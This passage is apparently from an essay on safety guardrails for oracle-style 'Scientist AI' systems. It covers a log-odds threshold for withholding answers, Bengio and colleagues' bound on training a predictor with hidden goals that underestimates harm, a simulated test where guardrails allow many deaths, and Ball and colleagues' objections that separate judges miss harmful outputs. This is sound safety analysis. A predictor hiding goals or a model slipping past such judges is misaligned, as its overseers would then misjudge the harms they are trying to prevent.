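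Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of harm if it answers, *p*<sub>1</sub>, with the probability if it stays silent, *p*<sub>0</sub>. It withholds the answer if the difference in log-odds is greater than a threshold:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

This measures relative change, so it has the same weakness as uplift ratios. A rise from one in a billion to ten in a billion scores 2.30, while a rise from 10% to 50% scores 2.20. With a threshold of 2.25, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second. Designers would probably also want to limit the added probability.

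Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training data equally well, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. To use invented figures, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that *R* should be tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But the paper gives no measurements of *C* or *R* for a real system. It also specifies what converting ordinary text must achieve without giving a finished method for doing it.

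The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor, but not mistakes caused by missing data or people who deliberately misuse a sound predictor. Both gaps matter for research results. In December 1938, even a predictor with no hidden goals might not have flagged Hahn and Strassmann's traces of barium as dangerous, because the evidence that they mattered did not exist yet.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested guardrails of this kind in a simple simulated world where a harmful action kills the agent. With some settings, a guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing harm. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities allowed many deaths when its threshold was 10%, because small risks accumulate. If 25 actions each carry a 9% risk, the chance of at least one death is 91%.

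Ball and colleagues object that a separate judge may miss harmful outputs, as output filters can in their theorem. The 2025 proposal would use one Scientist AI to suggest experiments and a stronger one to assess their safety. Ball and colleagues question why the first would need the second if it is as trustworthy as its designers intend. They add that carrying out some actions may be the only way to find out how much harm they do.

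The question has a reasonable answer, because a system with no bad intentions can still propose a dangerous experiment, and assessing the experiment's effects is a separate task. The last point is harder to answer, because a predictor whose output reflects its uncertainty about a new kind of experiment can only support caution, and somebody still has to choose the threshold.

### What a short answer leaves out

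A list of approved answers contains only what people thought of before they asked. It works for choosing among known options, such as which of 1,000 known compounds to test first, and a good choice there may be very valuable. But most of the value of research lies in ideas that nobody could have put on the list. Narrow answers also make advice worse. The medical trial went badly partly because people and models failed to exchange the right information, and a system that can only answer yes or no can't ask about a symptom the user left out.

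Armstrong acknowledges in the contest post that with either of his designs, people can no longer ask whatever they like or have a long discussion to clarify terms. He still thinks a surprising amount of good work is possible.

Shortening an answer can also make it harder to tell whether it is true. If an oracle had correctly answered "no" when asked whether Kempe's map-colouring proof was correct, mathematicians would have had to trust it or find the flaw themselves. Heawood's map was a much longer answer, but mathematicians could use it to check that the proof was flawed.
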